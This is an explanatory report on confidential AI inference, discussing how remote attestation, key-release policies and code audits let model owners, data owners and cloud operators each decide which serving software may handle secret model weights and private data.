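# Who decides which software a confidential AI service may run: model owners, operators and data owners

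## The three parties and how software is accepted

A confidential AI service runs an AI model inside protected hardware so that the company that owns the machines cannot read the data they process. Ordinary encryption protects files on disk and messages on a network, but it doesn't protect a prompt while the computer is answering it, because the computer needs the prompt in readable form in its memory. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes this gap and one such service, which the Canadian developer Cohere sells to companies with the promise that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see their data.

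Mathematical methods can compute on encrypted data, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which is too much for a large model that has to answer while someone waits. Hardware protection adds far less overhead, and its use is spreading. The paper cites a 2025 poll of more than 600 IT leaders by the market researcher IDC, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

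The hardware keeps outsiders out of the memory, but it does not control what the program inside does. That program handles both the prompts and the model unencrypted, so a hidden logging function could leak sensitive data, such as patient records, however well the chip is protected. Anyone who puts a secret into the machine therefore wants to know which program will handle it and to have a say in choosing it.

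### A hospital, a laboratory and a cloud company

A hospital might want an AI model to summarise patient records. The model it prefers belongs to an AI laboratory, which keeps the weights secret. Weights are the numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone who copies them has the model. The service runs on a cloud company's machines. The laboratory is the model owner, the hospital is the data owner and the cloud company is the operator.

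*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and the AI developer Anthropic, describes what each party wants. The model owner wants to keep the model's weights and architecture confidential without having to trust the other two parties. The data owner wants the same for its inputs and outputs. The operator wants to host the service and be able to assure the other two that it has no access to their secrets.

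The design treats each party as a threat actor to the others, even if none of them suspects another. A hospital may think well of the laboratory and still worry about a dishonest employee there, or an intruder who has taken over the laboratory's accounts. A design that protects against a hostile laboratory also protects against these threats. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also assume an attacker with complete control of every machine and network outside the protected area.

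Pattern Labs and Anthropic say less about the risks to the operator. NVIDIA points out in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* that a company that runs other people's software on its hardware cannot assume the software is benign. It may contain malicious code or try to break out into the host. Protected hardware makes this worse in one respect, because the operator can no longer see what the software is doing.

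The same organisation may hold more than one of these positions. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its 2026 reference design for proprietary models explains that AI laboratories usually protect their models by serving them from the cloud, while many customers would rather process data on systems they control. Under that design, the laboratory ships an encrypted model to the customer's premises, so the hospital's own IT staff would be the operator. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* starts from a similar case, in which a company keeps sensitive records on its own machines and a model provider wants only approved software to use its weights. It calls both requirements reasonable. The case is harder when the operator is a separate cloud company, because the hospital then controls neither the software nor the building.

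### How a machine proves what it is running

The protected area is a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The hardware blocks access to its memory, even by the host machine's operating system, and disables the debugging features that would let someone watch or alter a running program. A TEE can also produce signed proof of which software it has loaded.

That proof rests on a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software that the system computes as the TEE starts. The hash is a short string that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The hardware signs the measurement with a key bound to the chip, and the signed statement is the attestation evidence. Remote attestation means sending this evidence to a distant party, who checks it.

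In practice, "the measurement" is usually several values, and *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the common cases. With Intel's SGX, the hash covers a single program image. With AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect a whole virtual machine, it covers the machine's initial memory, and whatever the machine loads later needs a separate record. If the software comes as a container (an application packaged with everything it needs), the checker follows a chain in which the launch measurement confirms the base system, another field in the evidence holds the hash of a policy, and the policy specifies the hash of the one container that may start. A release of the serving code (the software that loads the weights, receives prompts and returns outputs) therefore corresponds to a set of hashes, and changing any of them makes it a different release.

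All of this assumes that the software does not change. According to *Sharing is caring* (2026), TEEs date from a time when designers could expect a program to be static, open to audit and complete when it was measured. An AI agent that writes and runs new code as it works does not meet that expectation, because the new code did not exist when the hardware took the measurement. A service that only loads a model and answers prompts meets it much better.

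The usual vocabulary for the checking comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical specifications for the internet. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe a general architecture for remote attestation, known as RATS, and divide the work among roles:

- The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier appraises the evidence, using a policy that the verifier's owner has set.
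- The relying party takes the verifier's result and decides something on the strength of it, such as whether to hand over a secret.
- The reference value provider supplies the reference values, which are the measurements that the verifier should expect to see.

The reference values and the policy together form an allow-list. It can be a plain list of hashes, but Birkholz and colleagues also permit comparisons other than equality. Imamura gives the example of a policy that accepts a range of versions of a library but rejects those with severe known flaws.

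RFC 9334 assigns none of these roles to a particular kind of organisation. One entity can hold several, and one device may have to produce evidence for several relying parties. Among the use cases that Birkholz and colleagues list are a manufacturer who releases a secret machine-learning model only to devices that pass attestation, and an organisation that does the same with confidential records such as health data. The hospital's service combines the two on one machine:

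| Role | Before the laboratory releases its weights | Before the hospital sends its data |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The TEE on the cloud company's machine | The same TEE |
| Relying party | The service that holds the key to the weights | The hospital's client software |
| Verifier | A program that applies the laboratory's policy | The client itself, or a service that the hospital trusts |
| Reference value provider | The laboratory, or whoever built the serving code | Open to dispute: the laboratory, the operator, an outside auditor or the hospital |

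Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. The laboratory and the hospital can receive identical evidence from the same TEE and reach different decisions about whether to trust it.

### Two gates

The laboratory's check comes first, because without weights there is nothing for the hospital to use. NVIDIA, in *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, gives the order of events, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic supply some of the cryptographic detail:

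1. The laboratory encrypts the weights, places the key in a key service and writes the policy for its release. (Where that key service sits, and who administers it, has a large bearing on who is really in control.)
2. The cloud company starts a TEE with the serving code. The encrypted weights can wait in ordinary storage.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The TEE includes it in its evidence, which stops anyone from replaying an old response.
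4. The verifier compares the evidence from the main processor, the graphics processor and the software with the reference values and the policy. Stale evidence, unexpected firmware or a disabled security feature leads to a refusal.
5. The key service encrypts the weights' key with a public key that the TEE has just generated and included in its evidence. Only that TEE can open the result.
6. The serving code decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

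NVIDIA calls attestation "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable", which is a fair description for the laboratory. But the policy has to cover configuration as well as code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key service would also release keys to a TEE in debug mode, an attacker could read the weights even though the software is genuine. Some vendors want to standardise the policy. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from OPAQUE, ties a model's weights to approved hardware, but Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips.

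The hospital's gate works in much the same way, but it protects patient records. The hospital's client software asks the TEE for evidence and checks the measurements against the hospital's own reference values. If they match, the client encrypts the records with the public key from the evidence, so they can be read only inside the TEE. The hospital can also leave the data's key with its own key service, under a policy that releases it only to an approved TEE. Both versions protect the records from the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which the operator decrypts each prompt and passes it to the TEE, which keeps the laboratory's gate but leaves the hospital without one.

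Clients can have a verifier assess raw evidence for them. In RFC 9334's background-check model, the relying party sends the evidence to a verifier, which returns a result. In the passport model, the TEE obtains the result from a verifier and shows it to many relying parties. The passport model saves a small hospital considerable work, but the hospital then depends on a verifier policy that another organisation wrote, even if its client applies its own rule to the result.

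*PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) already described this double check with very similar parties. In its example, a medical company, Acme, has a secret model that detects disease in radiology images and wants to offer it to hospitals through someone else's cloud. Acme uploads its program, attests the TEE and sends the encrypted weights. Each hospital then attests the same TEE, agrees on a separate secret key with it and sends its images. Neither the cloud provider nor the other hospitals learn anything from the exchange, and Acme sees no images.

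The adversary in that design is the cloud provider. The correct program is the one Acme uploaded, and a hospital that attests the TEE confirms that this program is still there. That is enough if the hospital accepts Acme's program. If it does not, the two gates need different lists.

### Three questions about one measurement

A release has to satisfy three parties with different concerns. The laboratory that owns the model asks whether the code can leak its weights, the hospital that owns the data asks whether the code can leak that data, and the operator asks whether the code is patched and fit to run. All three receive the same hashes in the evidence.

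The serving code has to decrypt the model's weights to work, so the laboratory must be sure that the code does nothing else with them, such as sending out a copy through the channel it uses for answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that, for models with dangerous capabilities, the research institute RAND recommends that this code be prespecified, audited and signed, and that the audit establish that the code does not let the weights out.

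Data can leak through a deliberate log, but also through code written with no harmful intent. For example, a common operation in neural networks replaces negative numbers with zero, and its usual implementation has a branch that writes to memory only for some inputs. An attacker who controls the operating system can observe which memory the program touches, even though the contents stay encrypted. From those patterns alone, Grover and colleagues guessed what a model had recognised in an encrypted image, with 97% accuracy for handwritten digits and 71% for small colour photographs. They removed the leak by rewriting the branches automatically, which slowed 11 models by an average of 17%. The leaky version would have passed attestation because it was the software that everybody expected.

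All three questions come up again with every patch. When the operator updates the inference server, its measured state changes. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires someone to record the new measurements and approve a policy change before the key service will recognise the new state. Old releases also endanger the other parties. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the key service still accepts a retired release with a known flaw, an attacker can deliberately start that release, break into it and obtain the weights. They call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE).

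The hash is not enough to answer any of these questions. It identifies a program but guarantees nothing about its behaviour, a point Imamura traces back to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. If the source is public and the build is reproducible, anyone can compile the code and get the same hash, so the hospital can produce its own reference values. If the code is closed, the hospital has to rely on the developer for both the hash and the description of the program. It also matters who compiles the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the hospital cannot rule out an added function that reveals data if the laboratory compiles the code alone, and that the laboratory has the same problem with its weights if the operator does.

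Companies disagree about how much inspection the hospital needs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the data owner's ability to audit the code as an optional requirement, but add that without it the data owner must explicitly trust the model owner. NVIDIA, in *Trust & Threat Model*, says the parties usually don't need unrestricted review of each other's source code. They can instead agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules, and reserve source review or outside audits for the most sensitive deployments.

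But NVIDIA's list of what the design does not protect against includes a malicious system image from the model provider and an application that logs what users send. These risks are tolerable on the customer's premises, where the customer controls the network and can block unauthorized outgoing traffic. The hospital in the cloud lacks that control, so its main technical protection against the laboratory is its check on the code, which adds little if the laboratory supplied the reference values. Cohere apparently recognizes the problem. Kerner reports that it plans to publish the full serving stack of Model Vault as open source so that independent auditors can confirm that the software does not log or export data. Even then, an audit of the serving code would not show which model it has loaded, since a laboratory may keep the weight hash secret along with the weights.

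### When the lists do not match

Suppose the serving code has gone through four releases, R1 to R4. The laboratory accepts R2 and R3; it found a weakness in how R1 handles decrypted weights, and has yet to examine R4. The hospital's auditors have read R1 and R2 and nothing later. The cloud company dropped R1 because of an outdated driver and is willing to run the rest. Write M, D and O for the lists of the model owner, the data owner and the operator:

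M = {R2, R3}

D = {R1, R2}

O = {R2, R3, R4}

M ∩ D ∩ O = {R2}

Only R2 is on every party's list, so only R2 can run. No party has to know the others' lists or work out which releases they share, because each can stop the service on its own. The cloud company can decline to launch a release, the laboratory's key service can withhold the key, and the hospital's client can refuse to send anything.

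Now a researcher finds a serious flaw in R2, and the cloud company removes it from O, leaving {R3, R4}. The three lists then have no release in common, so the service stops, even though nobody has attacked it and every check has worked correctly.

The laboratory and the cloud company still agree on R3, so the quickest fix is for the hospital to accept it too, either after a rushed audit or by relying on someone's assurance. R4 would need approval from both the laboratory and the hospital. The cloud company could also go back to R2 for a week while the auditors work, but this would leave weights and records exposed to a flaw that attackers may know about by then. Each option burdens a different party, and the attestation procedure provides no basis for choosing between them.

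A release that everyone accepts becomes harder to find as the operator adds customers, because each new hospital has its own list of accepted releases and may rule out ones that the others accept. The operator can run different releases for different customers, but then it has to keep the old ones patched, and each patch is a new release that the laboratory and the customers have to approve.

There are four main proposals for who should decide. The first lets the model owner choose which software may run, on the grounds that a theft of the weights can't be undone and that the model owner already holds the key to them. The second relies on the data owner, or auditors the data owner trusts, to check the code, and the data owner sends data only to software that has been approved. The third lets the operator update the software whenever it chooses, provided that every release appears in a transparency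 log, an append-only public record in which outsiders can detect removed or altered entries. The fourth is joint approval, in which a quorum, an agreed number of approvers from the different parties, must sign each change before it takes effect.

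## The case for letting the model owner decide

A laboratory can patch faulty serving code and replace a leaked password, but it cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. The thief has a working copy and can run it without permission or pass it on to anyone. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites the older example of DVD encryption, which became permanently useless after its decryption key leaked by accident.

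Every release that the key service accepts can decrypt the weights, so adding a release to its list means trusting the release's developers with the whole model. If the cloud company or the hospital could add one alone, the weights would be only as safe as that organisation's code review. The case for model-owner control is that nobody else should be able to add a release.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can steal encrypted weights and keep them until someone breaches the key service or breaks the cipher. A lab that ships its model to customers' premises gives out encrypted copies, so it has to guard the key for as long as the model is worth stealing.

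The hospital can make a similar argument, because nobody can recall leaked patient records either. The laboratory's best answer is that a model theft does harm on a larger scale. After one theft, the laboratory loses control of the model everywhere, and if the model has dangerous capabilities, the thief may harm people who never used the service. This is a good reason to give the laboratory a veto, but not to deny the hospital one. In the earlier example with four releases, the danger of theft justifies giving the key only to releases in M. The hospital could still refuse any release outside D. A laboratory that wants to decide alone needs a further argument, and the most plausible one is that it can recognize a weight leak better than anyone else.

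### How ordinary code can leak weights

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. At SL3, even the laboratory's own researchers may reach the weights only through software that is hard to abuse. RAND explains that this excludes much more than code that copies the weights directly. An engineer can copy the whole model by repeatedly running a seemingly harmless function that reads out a single weight, or can extract the weights with a function that runs the model and scores it by any formula the caller supplies. A hospital auditor looking for hidden logs of prompts could easily approve both functions.

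RAND also describes an alternative in which researchers may run any code they like on a server that limits its total output, for example to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. RAND's example server sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. That is only about 110 bytes a second, a line or two of text, for all users together. No commercial service could work under that limit, so commercial services have to rely on careful review of the code. For them, RAND suggests an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output, and recommends that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code.

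### RAND's two highest levels

SL4 and SL5 are for models with dangerous capabilities. The expected attackers range from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for these models, where it is available, on the following conditions:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and stays there.
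- The code in the TEE is prespecified, audited and signed, and the audit also checks that it uses the weights directly only where the AI workload needs them.

These conditions justify a short and strictly controlled allow-list, but they don't specify who should audit and sign the software. An outside auditor could meet them as well as the laboratory could. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that, at SL4 and above, a model owner may want to prevent even itself from accessing the weights from the start of training. A laboratory that does this is worried about its own staff, so it would make little sense to let any single employee approve new code.

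RAND has since extended the framework to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an appendix to a later RAND security guide, explains the technology and lists products but adds no rule on who approves code.

The most detailed later version of SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), places every system with direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave". Only software that the laboratory has specifically allowed can run there, and all code must first pass testing and be signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails.

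Thiergart and colleagues also describe a weakness in approving code piece by piece. An attacker may be able to combine several authorised operations into a sequence that extracts data, and current systems have no mechanism to prevent this. One possible remedy is to permit only larger blocks of code that reviewers have checked both individually and in combination. Another is to have the chip's firmware attest the order of tasks as well as the tasks themselves, as the research design Ascend-CC does.

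The draft standard would not suit the hospital's service because it allows no connection between the protected network and the outside world. It is meant mainly for laboratories whose models are close to automating AI research internally. The strictest rules on code therefore apply to models that outside customers could not reach. A laboratory that sells access to a model can adopt the standard's allow-list and signing, but not the isolation that reinforces them.

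### From encrypted weights to a running model

The key-release sequence described earlier lets the laboratory enforce its choice of code remotely. NVIDIA divides the full version into twelve steps, several of which depend on other parties.

The laboratory starts by encrypting the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the common method, envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, held by the key service, encrypts that key. The key service therefore handles only a short key, not the large file of weights. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the encrypted weights can be included in the image, kept on encrypted storage or fetched from a download service after the machine has started.

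Next, the operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the reference values for the guest system, the runtime policy, the image, the graphics processor (GPU) and the environment. Letting the operator register whatever it liked would undermine the laboratory. But elsewhere in the design, NVIDIA has the model owner define the approved measurements, so registration must be a clerical task that the laboratory checks.

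When the machine requests the key, its evidence has to cover both the main processor and the GPU, because they are separate devices and the weights have to move from one to the other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect the weights during this transfer. The main processor's TEE can decrypt them and encrypt them again for a second TEE on the GPU. Alternatively, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the host passes along data it cannot read. Either way, the GPU has to switch off features such as memory dumps and performance counters. If the policy checked only the main processor, an operator could pair the approved code with a GPU that still had those features on, and read the weights there.

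The sequence also defeats a relay attack, in which a machine running unapproved software forwards evidence from an approved machine. The key service encrypts the key so that only the TEE that produced the evidence can decrypt it.

### Where the key service sits

The sequence protects the laboratory only as long as nobody else can change the key service's answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

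| Location of the key service | Advantage | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's built-in service, under the laboratory's account | Convenient, and may support TEE policies already | An intruder in the account can edit the policy, and the provider can reach the service physically and through its network |
| A machine that belongs to the laboratory | Someone who takes over the cloud account cannot edit the policy | Traffic crosses an outside network, and the laboratory has to build a secure key store that checks evidence correctly |
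| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves protected memory | The laboratory still has to build the key service, and some TEEs make it hard to store a key |

An attacker who controls the laboratory's administrator account can defeat the built-in service. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the attacker takes over that account at Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, edits the policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts the model. This works even if the allow-list of measurements is perfect and all the approved code runs as intended. The cloud provider, one of the parties the laboratory wanted to exclude, could also bypass the policy.

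Running the key service on the laboratory's own machine stops an attacker from editing the policy through the cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it eliminates the risk of policy edits by an attacker, but that seems too strong, because an intruder in the laboratory's own systems, or a dishonest administrator there, could still edit the policy.

RAND's condition that the key stay in the TEE effectively requires the key service to run in a TEE too, which is the hardest arrangement to build. Some TEEs offer neither permanent storage nor a way to regenerate the same secret after a restart, so the laboratory may have to keep one TEE running all the time and hold the key in its encrypted memory. If that machine stops, the key is lost unless another TEE has a copy.

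Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key, whichever location the laboratory chooses. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when an approved machine needs to load the weights.

### NVIDIA's design for customers' machines

Model-owner control matters most when the model leaves the laboratory's premises, the case NVIDIA's 2026 reference design addresses. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* assigns the verifier, the reference values and the key-release service to the model owner, which can run them itself or contract someone else to. The model owner also builds the serving image, which is supposed to leave out unnecessary packages and disable interactive administrator access.

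The design has two versions, which differ in how much of the software the laboratory supplies. In the version for containers, the laboratory supplies the serving container, and a separate company supplies the guest system beneath it. In the version for virtual machines, NVIDIA gives the laboratory control of the whole guest image. Another party's update to the guest system or the runtime policy may still change the evidence and lead the key service to refuse to release the key.

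The customer decides who may call the service, which data goes in, where the outputs go, which outgoing connections are open, what the logs contain and how long they are kept. The customer never receives the decrypted weights or the keys. The operator can still switch the machines off at any time, so the laboratory cannot make anyone run the software it has approved.

This design gives the laboratory a strong position on paper but does not reach RAND's top two levels. RAND requires protection against physical attacks, which NVIDIA excludes from what it protects against, along with side channels (indirect leaks, for example through timing or power use). This gap is serious here because the machine stands in the customer's building, where the customer's staff can open it. The key also starts out in a separate release service, not in the TEE that runs the model. Thiergart and colleagues find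 a related gap in the hardware, because NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the main processor's TEE to isolate their memory and verify their code.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

NVIDIA's design describes how to divide the work, while the Weight Custody Manifest is a standard file format for the agreement. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the manifest in September 2026 as a developer preview, with a software kit and a test suite. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer".

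Siddique also wrote the Agentic AI Foundation's account of the format. A manifest identifies a particular set of weights and carries a release policy, which includes the accepted measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence a machine must provide. The manifest can also link to a signature that shows where the weights came from. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who operates the key-release service, both sign the policy. The data owner signs only if it is also the builder or the custodian.

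A requester needs more than valid signatures to obtain a key. The manifest must also be "pinned" in the key service, meaning that someone has recorded in advance exactly which manifest the service should trust. Otherwise, a requester could submit its own policy, properly signed with keys it controls. Pinning prevents this, but it also makes whoever configures the key service as important as the people who sign.

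The format also makes permission temporary. The protected software must renew its authorisation at a set interval or stop serving and wipe the key. This lets the laboratory end legitimate use, but it does nothing about weights that have already leaked. It also relies on the approved software to carry out the instruction and on a clock that the operator can't turn back. Siddique cautions that a key the program marks as wiped may still be in the machine's memory.

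Siddique demonstrated the central rule with two requests to the key service. He first supplied an approved measurement, and the service released the key. He then supplied a different measurement, as if someone had modified the serving software, and the service withheld the key because that measurement was not on the accepted list. Both requests used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and no model was involved.

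The test suite has the same limits. The reference software passed all 91 tests, which cover signatures, the release decision, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from other models. Pogorelec reports that the tests fall into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They use made-up certificate authorities in place of the chip makers' own and do not cryptographically verify the GPU's evidence. A pass therefore shows that the program applies its rules correctly to the inputs it receives, but not that a real chip would keep the weights secret or that a second company's implementation would behave the same way.

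OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. This is better evidence that the format can work with real hardware, though the vendor is reporting on its own setup. The chips are another weakness, because an attacker who has extracted a signing key from a processor can sign false evidence that the key service cannot distinguish from genuine evidence. OPAQUE acknowledges the published research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

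### If the approved code copies prompts

None of these measures stops the laboratory from approving a release that copies the hospital's prompts. The release's measurement would match the approved value, and the model would start normally.

The laboratory might have an honest reason to want such code. A competitor can train an imitation of a model on the model's answers, which is called distillation, and RAND's SL3 measures include monitoring for this. The monitoring combines each user's queries over time and compares queries across all users. A filter inside the TEE could do some of this monitoring, but comparing queries across many machines requires some information about the queries to leave each machine. The laboratory can therefore end up collecting data that the hospital wants to keep private because it wants to protect its weights. Customers already worry about this kind of collection.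 Kerner notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently faced public disputes over what data their systems accessed and retained.

The reply mentioned earlier is that the customer in NVIDIA's design controls the network and can block outgoing traffic. The customer can also read the logs before passing any to the laboratory. This protection works even if the customer has never seen the source code, and it is strong on a fully isolated machine.

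But a machine that has to obtain a key from the laboratory needs a connection to the key service, so it is not fully isolated. Encryption hides the contents of that connection from the customer. The customer can limit how much data passes through it, but this protects weights far better than prompts. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief would need centuries to copy a one-terabyte model, but the same connection could carry about 130 pages of patient notes in an hour, at 3,000 characters a page.

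The customer could partly solve this by opening the connection at start-up and closing it before anyone sends a prompt, since the key arrives before the first request. The customer would also have to deny the software any storage that survives a restart, or it could save prompts and send them the next time it asked for a key. With those precautions, the reply is strong when the service runs on the customer's own premises.

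Renewable authorisation makes preventing leaks harder, because the software has to contact the key service again while it is handling patient records. Longer intervals between contacts and small messages of fixed size would reduce how much could leak, but each contact could still leak some data. The laboratory has to choose between being able to withdraw permission quickly and letting the customer cut off the machine's outside connections.

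The reply is much weaker in the cloud, where the hospital does not control the network. Even an honest cloud company could not block every route by which data might leave, because the service has to answer other customers. A dishonest laboratory could open an ordinary account and send a prearranged query. The encrypted answer would contain the hospital's records but look like normal use to the cloud company.

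The hospital's remaining defence is to find out what the code does. Cohere's plan to publish its serving software would allow this, but NVIDIA includes serving code in what a model owner needs to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the program in the TEE should contain none of the model owner's secrets, because anyone who obtains the image could reverse-engineer it. They recommend a generic program that can load many models and rarely needs to change. A model owner that followed this advice could let others inspect the code without exposing its weights or giving up its veto.

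## The case for letting the data owner check the code

A laboratory that keeps its secrets out of the serving code can let the hospital read that code. The case for data-owner control is that the hospital should insist on being able to read it, and send records only to a release that it, or an auditor it trusts, has checked.

Xie, Wu and colleagues write in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". A hospital that can't match the attested hash to source code it can read therefore trusts whoever published the hash.

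Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply this argument more strictly to weights than to data. They require that the model owner be able to audit the path its weights take through the program, but make the audit optional for the data owner. It is hard to see why weights and data should differ here, and they later conclude in the same paper that all parties must be able to audit the source code.

### What the client checks before it sends data

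The hospital enforces its decision with client software that runs on its own machines, between its applications and the service. Xie and colleagues built such a client for a research prototype called AEGIS, and Cohere requires one for the encrypted version of Model Vault. The check goes roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a nonce and asks for evidence. The TEE returns its measurements, the nonce and a fingerprint of an encryption key that it has just generated.
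2. The client verifies that the signature on the evidence leads back to the chip maker and that debug mode is off.
3. It compares the measurements with pinned ones, meaning values that the hospital accepted earlier and stored.
4. It confirms that the nonce is its own and that the key in the evidence is the key of the connection it is about to use.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts the records with that key. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

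The fourth step stops the cloud company from relaying genuine evidence while offering the hospital a key of its own.

The data owner needs to check the code before sending any data. Xie and colleagues criticise earlier attested services that let clients verify the machine only after sending their data. A hospital that discovers the wrong program at that point has already exposed its records. Cohere attaches an attestation certificate to its responses, which gives the customer a record of what served each request, but it is the check before sending that protects the data. In the AEGIS prototype, opening an attested session took only 12 milliseconds.

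### From source code to a pinned measurement

A pinned value is only as good as the hospital's reason for choosing it. Xie and colleagues propose a procedure with four steps: audit, reproduce, pin and attest. The operator publishes the source code s, the build recipe R and the measurement m. The hospital or its auditor reads the source, follows the recipe on its own machine and checks that

Build(s, R) = m

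If the two sides agree, the client pins m. Xie and colleagues prove that any data the client then releases will reach only a TEE running the program built from s, unless an attacker can forge the hardware's evidence, forge the operator's signature or find two programs with the same measurement. The proof does not show that the source is trustworthy, so the client still relies on the audit for that.

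The rebuild is necessary because a binary can be malicious even when the public source code is clean. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of XZ Utils, a widely used compression package that an attacker compromised in 2024. The attacker hid a malicious file in the archive that maintainers give to people building the software. The file was not in the public repository, so an auditor who read only the repository would have missed it.

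This gap also means that no party can rely on a binary that another party compiled alone, even if everyone has approved the source. Even an honest builder can unknowingly produce a compromised binary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that some tools for building TEE programs were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have planted malware in them.

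Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to give the parties access to the source code. Under shared source, the model owner and the operator jointly own the code and each audit it. The operator is supposed to protect its clients' data, but the hospital cannot inspect the code and has to trust the operator, one of the parties it wanted protection from. Open source lets the hospital or anyone else read the code, and a separate project can maintain it. Only open source supports the case for data-owner control, though a laboratory could offer nearly the same check by showing its code privately to the hospital's auditor.

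They also offer three ways to establish that the binary matches the source:

| Approach | How it works | What the hospital still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | One party publishes the binary, and the others build it themselves and compare | The source audit, and the compiler and other tools that all the builders share |
| Binary comparison | An analyst uses software such as BinDiff to compare the finished binary with the source | The analyst's skill in spotting a small, deliberate difference |
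| Third-party binary | An outside project builds the program and publishes its assurances | The outside project, unless somebody repeats its checks |

A reproducible build is the strongest of these because it does not matter who made the original binary. It is also demanding, because the compiler, the tool that assembles the container and the tool that packages it for the TEE must all give identical results every time. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough for the Dstack platform, treats reproducible builds as ideal but too complex for many real projects.

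Dstack's alternative is to run the whole build inside a TEE, starting from an exact version of the source. The hardware then attests to which source went in and which binary came out. Hugenroth and colleagues developed a similar system, which took 42 seconds to start and lengthened builds by 14%. It could also compile large existing projects without changes to their code. The hospital then doesn't need an independent rebuilder, but it must trust the build machine's hardware and software.

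### What Cohere lets its customers check

Cohere launched the encrypted version of Model Vault in September 2026. Cohere writes the serving software, operates the service and owns some of the models it offers, so when a hospital uses one of those models, Cohere is both model owner and operator. Cohere accepts in *Remote Attestation* that its code can see the customer's data inside the TEE and therefore has to be trustworthy.

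A customer can confirm that the processor and the GPU are genuine, that debugging is off, and that the firmware, operating system and container policy match an approved policy. On machines with AMD processors, customers can also check that policy themselves. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains how to hash the published policy file and compare the result with the hash in the attestation record. If the hashes differ, the check used a different policy. The guide also warns customers not to rely on the green shield in the Model Vault app, because nothing links what the app displays to the customer's own connection.

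The processor determines who compares the measurements. With AMD, Cohere's client proxy compares them on the customer's machine, and NVIDIA's attestation service helps with the GPU. With Intel, an outside service called Intel Trust Authority compares them and issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes. The AMD route involves fewer outside services, but Cohere's *Compliance* notes that a third party cannot verify its record later, because the proxy signs it with a temporary key. A hospital that has to satisfy a regulator may therefore prefer the token signed by Intel.

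It is less clear whether customers can read everything they are checking. Kerner reported at the launch that Cohere planned to publish the full serving stack. By November, Cohere's documentation described the system image, the container policy and the inference workload as open source and reproducibly built. That wording does not show that the release has happened, because Cohere's *Security Model* called the container images open source in August, a month before Kerner reported the release as a plan. Cohere does not appear to have announced the release since. Its verification guide covers policies and measurements but has no instructions for rebuilding the image. Until an outsider has rebuilt the image, a successful check shows only that the vault runs the software Cohere approved, which is less than Cohere promises. Some low-level firmware from the hardware and cloud companies will stay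 closed in any case.

Cohere also writes the list. Its proxy downloads new policies from a public repository and installs them after verifying a signature. The signature proves that the policy came from the expected release process and appears in a public log, but not that anyone outside Cohere has read the code behind it. In the earlier example, the hospital's list D would become whatever Cohere has released, unless the hospital adds its own check.

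### An open-source service for comparison

Tinfoil, which runs AI models in TEEs, bases its service on published code. Tinfoil (2025) describes a verifier that runs in the user's browser and matches the software in the TEE to a release on GitHub. Rebuilding the system image for every connection would take too long, so GitHub's servers build it and publish its measurement in a transparency log, and the client downloads that measurement.

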